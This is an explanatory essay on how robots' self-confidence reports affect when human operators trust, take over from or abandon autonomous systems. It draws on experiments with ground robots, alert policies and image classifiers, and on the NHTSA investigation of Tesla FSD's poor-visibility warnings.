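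People also had very little time to learn whether the reports were reliable. In the grid experiment, most people seem to have seen reports on only four tasks. Even if a random report were obviously wrong half the time, about 31 percent of people would see at most one wrong report in four. Someone who took over after a report that the robot would do badly often couldn't check it, because they wouldn't see how the robot would have done alone. People followed random reports in this short session, but they might not still follow them after a month.

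Some evidence from outside robotics suggests that experience could reduce the influence of reports. Rechkemmer and Yin studied how people respond to a machine learning model when they see several measures of its performance. The model's confidence in its predictions affected how accurate people believed it to be. But the accuracy people were told about or observed generally had more influence on whether they would follow its predictions and how much they trusted it. A dispatcher who has watched the truck fail for a week may therefore pay little attention to a report of "very good" tonight, even if it is right.

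The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Nisar Ahmed, who helped develop the self-confidence framework, co-wrote both papers on the grid experiment and both summaries of the truck experiment. No other group seems to have repeated either experiment. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, the 2025 paper on the surveillance aircraft, argues that such reports can help operators make informed decisions, but the study had no human participants.

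Conlon has also run a study in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot while doing other tasks. Its project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a robot that forecasts its competence before a task and updates the forecast as it explores, but doesn't yet give results. The study could show whether reports help people divide their attention, which neither online experiment tested. But because the robot gives both advance reports and updates, the study may not show how much the advance reports contribute by themselves.

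## What happens when reports change during the task, or are wrong?

A report that was right when the doughnut truck left can be wrong ten minutes later because a sensor has failed or the gang has moved. An updated report doesn't help a dispatcher who can only send the truck or cancel the delivery, but it is useful if the dispatcher can also call the truck back or steer it by remote control. The designers then have to decide when the truck should make a new forecast and when the dispatcher should see it.

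### Recalculating only after a surprise

A truck could recalculate its outcome score every second, but each calculation takes many simulated journeys, and most of them would only confirm the previous score. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed a method that recalculates only when events stop matching the robot's model:

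1. Before the task, the robot simulates it several times, then calculates and reports an outcome score. It also stores the position it expects to have at each moment, as an average and a spread.
2. Every second during the task, it compares its real position with the stored prediction, using the surprise index, which is low if the model considered that position unlikely.
3. It calculates the index separately for each quantity that the designers chose to monitor, and keeps the lowest value.
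4. If that value is above a threshold, δ, the robot carries on and the old report stands.
5. If the value is below δ, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present position, including any obstacles it has detected on the way. It reports the new score and stores the new predictions.

Suppose the truck's model predicts that it will have covered 10 kilometres after 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre and a bell-shaped spread. The index is 0.32 if the truck has covered 9 kilometres, 0.05 at 8 and 0.003 at 7. With δ = 0.05, the truck makes a new forecast if it is about 2 kilometres behind or ahead, because the index falls as the prediction error grows in either direction. Conlon and colleagues want the robot to react to good surprises too, since a robot that is doing better than expected may need less supervision.

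What the truck monitors determines which problems it notices, and how soon. If it monitors only its position, it won't react to a battery that drains twice as fast as expected until the truck slows down. It also won't react to a bridge that has just closed several streets ahead, because the truck's position will still match the plan until it reaches the bridge.

A higher threshold makes the robot more sensitive. Even with a perfect model, a robot that checks three independent quantities against a threshold of δ = 0.05 would make a new forecast on about 14 percent of checks. In their threshold tests, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum for the predicted spread so that small deviations from an overconfident model's predictions would not all count as surprises. They suggest a high threshold for a rover on Mars, where early warning is worth some delay, and a lower one for a robot that delivers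 food in San Francisco.

### Up-to-date forecasts can arrive late

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot in a 4 by 10 metre area, in simulation and in a laboratory. In the first condition, the robot's model included a patch of rough ground on its path. In the second, the model omitted the rough ground, and in the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked the way. The laboratory version used sandbags and a cardboard box. Over 20 runs in each condition, the average index was significantly lower when the model was missing something, both in simulation and on the real robot.

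They then tried seven thresholds in simulation, with rough ground followed by a wall. Higher thresholds kept the forecast more current but took more computing. The check for surprises took 0.003 seconds, while a new forecast took 46 seconds on average, even though it used only ten simulated drives. The robot had 60 seconds to finish driving, not counting the time spent on forecasts. Excluding that time was reasonable for comparing thresholds, but a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 640 metres before its new forecast was ready.

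Conlon and colleagues measured the accuracy of the triggered forecasts by comparing them with forecasts that the same simulator produced at every step. The accuracy figures therefore show how closely the triggered forecasts match the step-by-step ones, but not whether either kind predicts success.

There is a smaller problem with the formula. This version of the outcome score runs from 0 to 1, and the paper calculates it as

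score = 1 / (1 + e^(−UPM/LPM)).

Neither UPM nor LPM can be negative, so this formula can't give a score below 0.5. But the robot's score fell almost to zero when it detected the wall, so the software probably used a different formula. Replacing the ratio with its logarithm would give UPM / (UPM + LPM), which is the usual outcome score converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

### A demonstration with one supervisor

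None of these tests involved an operator. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* also describes ten demonstration drives in which Conlon himself supervised the real robot. Each time, someone placed a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, the surprise index fell and the software made a new forecast. When the display showed "very bad confidence", Conlon took over with a game controller and drove around the box. He then handed control back, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and drove the rest of the way by itself.

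The drives show that the method works on a real robot from start to finish. They can't show whether reports affect when other people take over, because Conlon had helped to design the method and knew what each rating meant. The box also made the decision to take over easy, since a supervisor with a video link would probably notice a robot standing still in front of it. Reports would help more with problems that are harder to see, such as soft ground that will make the robot late.

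Updates are also useful only to someone who can respond in time. University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes a two-week mission at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where a crew of six used a robot that estimated its chances of success before each task. The station simulates the communication delay between Mars and Earth. When the robot had problems, the mission commander had to email Conlon in Colorado and wait for an answer. A supervisor on Earth would get a Mars rover's warning too late to take over, so live reports would have to go to people near the rover.

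### Do people act on a display that changes?

Evidence from other kinds of automation suggests that live updates can help. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots using an aid for detecting and handling in-flight icing. According to the literature review in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (2022), pilots who saw continually updated confidence values adjusted their decisions and made more accurate ones than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

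But people can also overlook a display that is always there. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people used a drone to look for potholes, either checking for themselves or leaving the inspection to the drone. Partway through, the weather turned bad. The screen and the sound made this obvious, and a reliability indicator showed a large drop in the drone's performance. People who had only the indicator went on using the automatic inspection about as much as before, although they would have done better checking for themselves.

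Four other groups also got a cue when their choices suggested that they trusted the drone too much or too little. In bad weather, all four were better at telling real potholes from false ones than the group without cues, and the difference was statistically significant for people who got a verbal cue. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. The cues probably helped, but less than one might hope given how the group without them behaved.

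In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles, information about the automation's confidence didn't improve the accuracy or speed of people's decisions, their workload or their trust, possibly because they had nothing else to do and could check the advice themselves. In earlier studies where graded warnings did help, people also had a second task. If that explanation is right, live reports help busy operators most, but those operators are also the most likely to miss a small change on a screen.

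### Alerts for a busy supervisor

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested alerts on people who were busy. Twenty participants supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, and could guide it by placing waypoints on a map. Throughout each ten-minute session, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly. Everyone did one session without alerts, one with alerts based on fixed rules and one with alerts from a learned policy, in random order.

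The fixed rules triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy was a neural network that the researchers trained on 134 simulated missions. They rewarded it for alerts that led to useful help and penalised it for unnecessary ones. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person stepped in.

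| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 19 percent more than without alerts and 14 percent more than with fixed rules, and people reported the lowest workload. All of these differences were statistically significant. The learned policy probably helped because it mainly cut useless alerts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight useful and nine useless alerts per session with the fixed rules, and seven useful and four useless with the learned policy.

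Trust didn't differ significantly between the three sessions. With 20 people, the study could have missed a modest change, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which reports affected people's behaviour more than their questionnaire answers. Participants said the alerts were most useful when they were focused on the labelling task.

Unlike these alerts, a self-confidence report covers only how well the robot will do alone. A robot that expects to do badly shouldn't necessarily interrupt its supervisor, because the supervisor may not be able to help. Jiang and colleagues found that the policy triggered alerts most often when the robot would probably make little progress alone and help would probably make a difference. Alerts based only on the outcome score would not account for whether the supervisor can help.

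Most participants were novices, and all of them worked with the same robot in the same kind of environment. Experienced supervisors may need fewer alerts, or different ones.

### When the confidence scores are poor

Even a well-timed report can do harm if it is wrong. In 2021, Ingram and colleagues tested whether people would trust an image classifier more if they could see its confidence in each label. Trust mostly followed the classifier's accuracy, and showing its confidence didn't increase trust.

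Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, suggest that the problem was the confidence scores. Ingram and colleagues had used the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. Warmsley and colleagues compared such scores with those from a second neural network that they trained to output 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong.

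Their participants worked with two classifiers, one with each kind of score, that were both right on 80 percent of images. For each of 50 images, the classifier either requested help or reported that it needed none. The participant had five seconds to choose whether to label the image or leave it to the classifier, then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust so far. Eight people took part in the first round and eight in the second, which used a different method for deciding when the classifier would request help.

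In the first round, people reported about 34 percent more trust in the classifier with the learned scores. Their decisions also improved:

| Average over 50 images | Label probabilities | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right (40 images) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Wrong labels that people let through (10 images) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The first two rows are the better evidence, because both classifiers were equally accurate and a rise in trust could just as well have made people careless. With better scores, people took over less often when the classifier was right and more often when it was wrong. Poor scores therefore led to disuse and misuse in the same session, causing about five needless takeovers and two missed errors for every 50 images. The second round gave similar results, with a 52 percent difference in trust.

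The study by Warmsley and colleagues doesn't settle why Ingram and colleagues found no benefit. Ingram and colleagues compared scores with no scores, whereas Warmsley and colleagues compared good scores with poor ones. Because the latter study had no group without scores, it can't show whether good scores raised trust, poor scores lowered it, or both. The scores also controlled the requests for help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing better scores from that of getting better-timed requests.

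All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories who had experience with AI. The company also employs the researchers and has a patent pending on the system. The images were easy for people to label, so taking over nearly always worked. With a robot in difficult terrain, a needless takeover could cause a failure.

*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a display of weather risks along a flight path and found that it helped people much more when it was highly accurate. With a highly accurate version, the Brier score of people's judgements was 41 percent better than without the display. With a version closer to the accuracy of present-day forecasts, it was only 7 percent better. Even with the display, people's judgements were much less well calibrated than the tool.

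### How long does a wrong report go unnoticed?

Overconfidence is usually easier to discover than underconfidence. Suppose a robot reports a 90 percent chance of success before every task but succeeds only 60 percent of the time. A failure is four times as likely at a true success rate of 60 percent as at 90 percent, so a few failures soon reveal that the robot is overconfident. An ideal observer who initially considered both rates equally likely would need about seven tasks, on average, to judge 60 percent ten times as likely as 90 percent.

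Now suppose the robot reports 60 percent and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The observer would need about ten tasks to detect the error, because each success is only 1.5 times as likely at a 90 percent success rate as at 60 percent. If the robot's low reports lead the operator to take over on four tasks out of five, though, the operator will see ten of the robot's own results only after about 50 tasks.

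Real people are probably slower than this. The participants in the pothole experiment didn't change how much they relied on the drone even when its indicator, the screen and the sound all indicated a problem. They ignored a correct report, and people without any such signals probably wouldn't notice an incorrect one sooner.

Simulation can help show whether a takeover was necessary. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations, once with human help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so the interventions were worth making on average. A company could replay real takeovers the same way and look for cases where the robot would have managed alone, although an error in the simulator could hide them.

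Some systems also adjust their reports to the operator's reactions, which can make a mistake last longer. In the first round of the image experiment, the classifier asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50 percent. The software lowered this threshold by five points each time a person ignored a request, and raised it by the same amount each time a person took over without a request. Someone who ignored ten requests in a row would have switched them off, even if the classifier had needed help every time. The rule makes sense for people who ignore requests because they know better, but it treats inattentive people the same way.

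### How often, how coarsely and in what form

The evidence favours interrupting people rarely, at moments when they can do something useful. Warmsley and colleagues describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada that shows confidence information only when it is likely to improve how people rely on the system. It used fewer cues and still avoided over-reliance and under-reliance.

Designers should therefore separate new forecasts from alerts. In Conlon and colleagues' method, every surprise leads to a new report, even if the forecast hardly changes. Suppose a dispatcher would call the truck back if its chance of success fell below 60 percent. A drop from 95 to 85 percent only needs a quiet update on the screen, while a drop from 65 to 55 should set off an alert. If the forecast then hovers around 60, the software could wait until it has moved at least five points past 60 before alerting the dispatcher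 again.

The dispatcher also needs to know when a forecast is out of date. A new one might take 46 seconds, and until it arrives the old rating could still read "very good" even though the truck has already detected that its model is wrong. The display in Conlon's demonstration showed a model rating next to the outcome rating, which helps. The display would be harder to misread if it replaced the old rating with "recalculating".

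Reports based on a few simulations should be coarse. If the true chance of success is 70 percent and the robot runs ten simulations, two forecasts of the same situation will typically differ by about 20 percentage points. A dispatcher watching the exact figure would see it jump even when nothing had changed. With 1,000 simulations, the typical difference falls to about 2 points, and an exact figure becomes meaningful.

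The number of levels should match the number of things the operator can do. In the earlier grid experiment, people treated five ratings mostly as two, which makes sense when the main choice is whether to drive. Conlon and colleagues suggest that "fair" could be a signal to watch the robot more closely without taking over. Three levels would then be enough, one each for leaving the robot alone, watching it, and taking over.

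An alert should also give the reason for the change, such as "rough ground ahead, arrival on time now unlikely". No study here directly compares such messages with bare ratings. But in the experiment on uninhabited vehicles, people made better decisions when the automation explained the basis of its advice, and showing its confidence didn't have that effect. A reason also lets the operator catch some wrong reports. For example, a dispatcher who knows that workers repaired the road yesterday can discount a warning about rough ground.

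Finally, a robot's display could show operators how accurate its earlier reports were. The weather study suggests telling people how accurate a tool is expected to be, and a line such as "finished 41 of the last 50 tasks rated good" could do this. The count should include only tasks the robot did alone, and there may be very few of these with low ratings.

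## Can self-confidence reports prevent misuse, disuse and abuse, or do they cause them?

A self-confidence report can prevent a mistake only if it reaches the person about to make that mistake, and that person is free to act on it. The dispatcher decides whether to send the doughnut truck tonight, so a report can directly affect misuse and disuse. The managers who bought the truck could commit abuse by putting it on the wrong roads, but they may never see a report.

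### When a high report ends the checking

A low report should prevent misuse by stopping the dispatcher from sending the truck into a storm, but a dispatcher whose pay depends on the number of trucks sent, or whose manager questions every cancellation, may send it anyway.

Reports of high confidence can cause misuse by leading people to stop checking. Suppose the company has a supervisor who oversees 1,000 runs and can take over any truck remotely. The software rates 800 runs highly and 200 poorly. Unless someone steps in, 40 percent of the poorly rated runs will fail. Without ratings, the supervisor spreads their attention evenly and prevents half of all failures. With ratings, they watch only the poorly rated runs, where they prevent 90 percent of failures, and ignore the 800 rated highly.

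If 2 percent of the highly rated runs would fail, the ratings cut the number of failures from 48 to 24. If 10 percent would fail, the ratings raise it from 80 to 88. The break-even point is 8 percent, so a fairly small amount of overconfidence can make the ratings harmful. The supervisor is also unlikely to notice the overconfidence early, because they have stopped watching the highly rated runs.

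A long run of successes can have the same effect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's hardware may wear out while uneventful use makes its user more confident. The paper describes this user as the most important case to study, and one that single-session experiments can't detect.

Knowing that a robot is unreliable may not be enough to prevent misuse either. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people obeyed a visibly faulty home robot, even when it asked them to do something irreversible or something that affected someone's privacy. They did so although they rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy. A report of low self-confidence might have changed their opinion of the robot without changing what they did.

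### When low reports put people off

A high report can prevent disuse by persuading a cautious dispatcher to send a truck that can do the job. If the truck then arrives, the dispatcher has some evidence that the reports are worth following. That can break the cycle of distrust that Lee and See describe.

Low reports can cause disuse even when they are accurate. Suppose the truck displays "bad" on nights when its chance of success is 70 percent, and a lost truck costs as much as four deliveries are worth. The dispatcher should cancel on those nights, since sending the truck would lose the value of half a delivery on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). But a dispatcher who sends it anyway will see it arrive seven times out of ten, and could easily conclude that the warnings are usually false and start ignoring them, as people do with false alarms.

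It is probably better to keep self-confidence reports as accurate as possible and let the operator set a higher threshold for acting on them than to make the reports pessimistic. The operator can then see how much safety the higher threshold adds and how many deliveries it cancels. Pagliarani and colleagues note that overestimating a robot can lead to unexpected physical contact, while underestimating it only leaves useful abilities unused. This is a good reason to be cautious around people, but a robot that stops or withdraws too often can't collaborate with anyone. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing whether a robot's caution subsides once it has enough information.

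### Deciding where to use the robot

Managers usually decide where to use a robot long before it first reports on a real task. Neither online experiment on advance reports included this decision, because the researchers had already chosen the robot and the task. There is no evidence yet that self-confidence reports prevent abuse.

Self-confidence reports could still be useful when a company buys a robot. Israelsen and colleagues compare a person judging a robot to an employer deciding which robots to hire and which tasks to give them. They contrast a broad claim, that a drone can carry heavy packages a long way in rough weather, with a specific one, that it can carry 2 kilograms over 5 miles in winds under 10 knots. A buyer can compare only the specific claim with their own packages, distances and weather.

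The doughnut company could ask the seller to run the truck's software on 200 of last year's deliveries, using the company's maps and deadlines. If the software gave 50 a poor rating and most of those were in one district, the company could use human drivers there. It would also have to test the truck on some real deliveries, because the software might lack information about what makes the district difficult.

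Confidence reports from daily work could later reveal that deploying a robot was a bad choice. A dispatcher who gets a report of low confidence can cancel one delivery, but if trucks in a district report low confidence on 40 nights out of 100, someone should ask whether the trucks belong there. The company would have to send that count to a manager with the authority to withdraw them.

Reports can also encourage abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. A manager who believes that the trucks will always give a warning may assign one supervisor to 20 of them instead of five. If several trucks then report trouble at once, the supervisor can't help them all.

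### Who decides what counts as good enough?

A buyer also has to know which competency standard a report is based on. Suppose a truck has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 30 minutes, a 30 percent chance of arriving in 50 and a 20 percent chance of taking 90. Its outcome score is −0.44 with a 40-minute deadline and 0.82 with a 75-minute deadline. On the scale from the aircraft study, the longer deadline would change the truck's rating from "bad" to "very good", although its expected journey is the same.

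Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring the people who set the standards are knowledgeable and unbiased could be "a major undertaking". A seller might set a standard too low to make the robot look capable, and a manager who has already bought it might do the same to justify the purchase. A safety officer who answers for accidents but not for cancelled deliveries might set a standard so high that the truck almost always reports low confidence. The dispatcher would then have to choose between disusing the truck and ignoring its reports.

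The people who would suffer from a failure should have some say in the standards for success. Customers could agree on the deadline, and the city could set the acceptable risk to other road users. The company could fix these standards before comparing robots and record any later changes. If a truck's average score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the month that someone relaxes the deadline, anyone who checks the record could see that the truck may not have improved.

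### Robots that gain trust in other ways

Even when a robot reports its competence honestly, other things affect how much people trust it. Pagliarani and colleagues write that commercial incentives reward adoption, engagement and perceived capability. They describe home robots with expressive faces and plush surfaces, advertised in carefully selected videos, and cite research in which cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy. Sellers have some reason for restraint, because customers with high expectations are more disappointed when a robot fails, but this happens only after they have bought it.

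An experiment with a robot dog shows how strong these other influences can be. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with the dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that helped them decipher a code. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students, and mostly useless ones or none at all for the other half. Within each half, the dog was either attentive or inattentive. When attentive, it followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. A hidden researcher controlled it throughout.

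Each student then answered nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answer to each. The dog was right on the first three, which were easy, and wrong on five of the other six. The researchers measured how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog, had them fill in a trust questionnaire, and interviewed them all. The table shows the share of students in each group who expressed high trust in the dog's abilities when they discussed the subject in the interviews.

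| Dog's performance in the search | Attentive | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 72% | 68% |
| Poor | 68% | 30% |

The questionnaire showed the same pattern. Students who searched with the attentive but error-prone dog also copied its wrong answers more often than those whose error-prone dog was inattentive. The evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.05) than for the questionnaire result (p < 0.001). With about 20 students in each group, the experiment can't show that attentiveness fully made up for poor performance.

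The researchers had told all the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. Despite this general warning, the attentive dog gained trust that its performance in the search didn't justify. But because everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced reliance. The experiment also didn't test a specific report, such as low confidence in the answer to one puzzle, which might have worked better.

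Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean towards workers and make cheerful gestures to keep their trust despite occasional errors. This could prevent disuse if the arm is generally good at its job and its errors are harmless. But if it sometimes drops heavy boxes, the same gestures could keep workers standing too close. Designers who add such gestures should test whether people still respond when the robot reports low confidence.

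### Combining reports with proof

Designers of self-confidence reports don't expect them to solve these problems alone. Israelsen and colleagues describe self-confidence and formal analysis as complementary "stool legs" that could support a larger system of assessment. Formal analysis expresses a task in logic and can give yes-or-no guarantees when chance plays no part, but it becomes much harder to compute when a lot is uncertain.

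For the doughnut truck, a hard assurance might establish that the software never orders a speed above 50 kilometres an hour. A self-confidence report would estimate whether the truck can get past the gang tonight at that speed. Testers could also apply a hard assurance to the report, such as by requiring the truck to warn its supervisor at least ten seconds before fog makes its cameras unusable. This requirement would especially help a buyer, who can demand the evidence before signing a contract.

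This reply is convincing as engineering, but it holds only if someone requires the tests and chooses the right conditions. US regulators are now examining a driver-assistance system, already on sale, whose warnings may not work in common conditions.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed software, called a degradation detection system, to recognise when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. This is a narrow form of self-assessment because it covers the car's vision and not its chance of completing the trip safely.

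In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating crashes that occurred in poor visibility while Tesla's FSD was in use. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision (such as glare and airborne dust or fog), gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Investigators found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

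According to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla said on an earnings call that it had developed a way to eliminate the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

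On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA (2026) says it is focusing on whether FSD can detect degraded vision and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The analysis was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel will consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

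The findings so far concern the warnings, and NHTSA's summary doesn't describe what the drivers were doing before the crashes. Some may have been watching the road and been blinded by the same glare as the cameras. But a driver who expects a warning has less reason to keep checking, and will probably take silence to mean that the cameras have a clear view. A warning system that fails silently therefore has much the same effect as a mistaken report of high self-confidence.

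### Would a self-confidence report have helped?

A report based on the same cameras probably wouldn't have helped much. If FSD hadn't detected the vehicle ahead, its simulated journeys would have contained no vehicle to hit, and its outcome score could have stayed high until the crash. Tesla's estimate for its update supports this, since even an improved warning system might have made a difference in only three of the nine incidents.

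Information from sources other than the cameras would have had a better chance of preventing these crashes. Software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and route, and it can get fog or dust warnings from a weather service. Before a trip, the car could then report low confidence for a westbound stretch that it will reach at sunset. The software could also lower its confidence in conditions like those in which other cars have crashed, as Israelsen and colleagues propose doing with past experience. These measures need no new sensors, but nobody has tested whether they would have prevented the crashes.

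The report would also have to come early enough. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who gets two seconds' warning has about 60 metres in which to understand the problem and brake. A report before the trip, or a minute before the difficult stretch, would give the driver time to take over calmly or choose another road.

Visibility is also only one part of a car's competence. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, after more than 50 reports. It notes that the violations seem to happen most often at intersections. In clear conditions, a display that showed only how well the cameras could see might reassure a driver just before the car broke a traffic law.

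A report of low confidence doesn't by itself make the car safe, either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because their software had detected a problem. Whatever the reason, a car that stops whenever it has low confidence can create a new danger on a motorway. Its designers need to plan what it will do if the driver doesn't take over.

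Drivers also hear safety claims from the manufacturer. In a letter based on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accuses Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and warns that these may affect how drivers use it. Markey is a critic of the company, and the accusation doesn't show that any driver changed their behaviour. But a driver who believes that FSD is on average far safer than a human has a reason to dismiss a report of low confidence on a particular road.

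### Who is to blame after a warning?

A seller could use self-confidence reports to move blame onto the operator. If the truck reports a 95 percent chance of success and the gang catches it, the seller can argue that the dispatcher knew about the other 5 percent and accepted the risk. Almost any report below 100 percent would support this argument. The seller would also have a reason to issue many warnings to protect itself in court, and operators would learn to ignore them.

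A warning justifies holding an operator responsible only if it was clear, came in time and left the operator a reasonable alternative. An alert half a second before a crash meets none of these conditions in practice, even if the car's records list it as a warning. A dispatcher whose manager punishes cancellations has no reasonable alternative, and the manager should share the blame.

Detailed records can protect either the user or the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a crash into a house in Texas that killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Tesla's Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A log of self-confidence reports could settle similar questions about who was at fault. If a truck reported "very good" until a second before it failed, the log would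 be evidence against its manufacturer.

The log has to be complete and available to investigators. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, which could have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported in November that redactions in federal records still limit what the public can learn about these crashes. If the seller alone controls the log, operators may be unable to prove that a warning came too late.

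### Aiming for enough trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that, before the robot starts work, teams agree on when it must signal uncertainty, when a person takes control, and what users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers are each responsible for. Under such an agreement, a slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need a person in control.

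Webb and Hunt's proposal is part of a wider approach they call trust satisficing, which means keeping trust high enough for the task at hand. A lot of earlier research has looked at trust repair, such as having a robot apologise or explain itself after a mistake. Webb and Hunt think this is too narrow, because the amount of trust a team needs also changes with the situation. A team could raise people's trust, or lower it with a timely warning if the robot is becoming a poor match for the task. It could also reduce the trust required by giving a person more control.

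Suppose the truck has failed three times this week and the dispatcher no longer wants to send it. A supervisor could drive the dangerous part of the route by remote control and leave the rest to the truck. The dispatcher would then need to trust the truck only on easy roads. This could prevent disuse without encouraging misuse, whereas an apology from the truck would not reduce the risk. Self-confidence reports for each part of the route would help the company decide where the supervisor should take over.

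To know when to act, the team would need to estimate trust during the mission. Webb and Hunt suggest using signs such as how often people override the robot or give it tasks. They tested another possible sign in an earlier experiment, in which 22 people each worked with two robots and the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Changes in a person's trust were correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. This might be a way to measure trust, but the experiment did not test whether managing trust improves results.

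The approach can also cause misuse. A commander who wants a mission to continue may decide that people need to trust the robot more, and the system could then raise their trust above what the robot's competence justifies. To avoid this, the team should first compare the robot's tested competence with what the task demands, and raise people's trust only if the robot is good enough.

### Common signals and a first lesson

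Operators who work with many kinds of robot also have to learn what each one's reports mean. Pagliarani and colleagues call for shared signals of capability and limitation, standardised like traffic signals, so that people can apply what they learn from one robot to others. A dispatcher who knew the signal for "outside tested conditions" from a delivery truck could recognise it on a drone.

Standard symbols would need to mean the same thing on every robot. In the aircraft study, "very good" could correspond to a success rate of only about 70 percent. If one seller showed a green light at 70 percent and another at 99, people would assume that the two robots were equally dependable, and misuse would become more likely. A standard would have to specify the task, the level of success and the test behind each signal. An independent tester should check each signal, since sellers would benefit from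 a green light.

Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend "capability onboarding", in which new users experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. They write that drivers of partially automated cars now learn what the system can't do by watching it fail during their first few drives. The doughnut company could instead have each new dispatcher send simulated trucks out on clear and stormy nights, see which ones get through, and compare the results with the reports.

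Pagliarani and colleagues would check whether the lesson worked by comparing users' beliefs about a robot with its test results. If a dispatcher expects the truck to get through 80 percent of storms and the real figure is 35, the dispatcher overestimates the truck by 45 percentage points. The researchers would record overestimates and underestimates separately so that they don't cancel out in an average. They would also measure how often people intervene or avoid using the robot.

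Onboarding could also prevent some abuse if the managers who choose where to use the robots have to attend. Its main weakness is that robots change. An update may let the truck handle rain but make it drive worse at night, while the dispatcher still remembers how the old version behaved. After each major update, the seller would have to tell the company what had changed, and the company would have to repeat the relevant part of the lesson.
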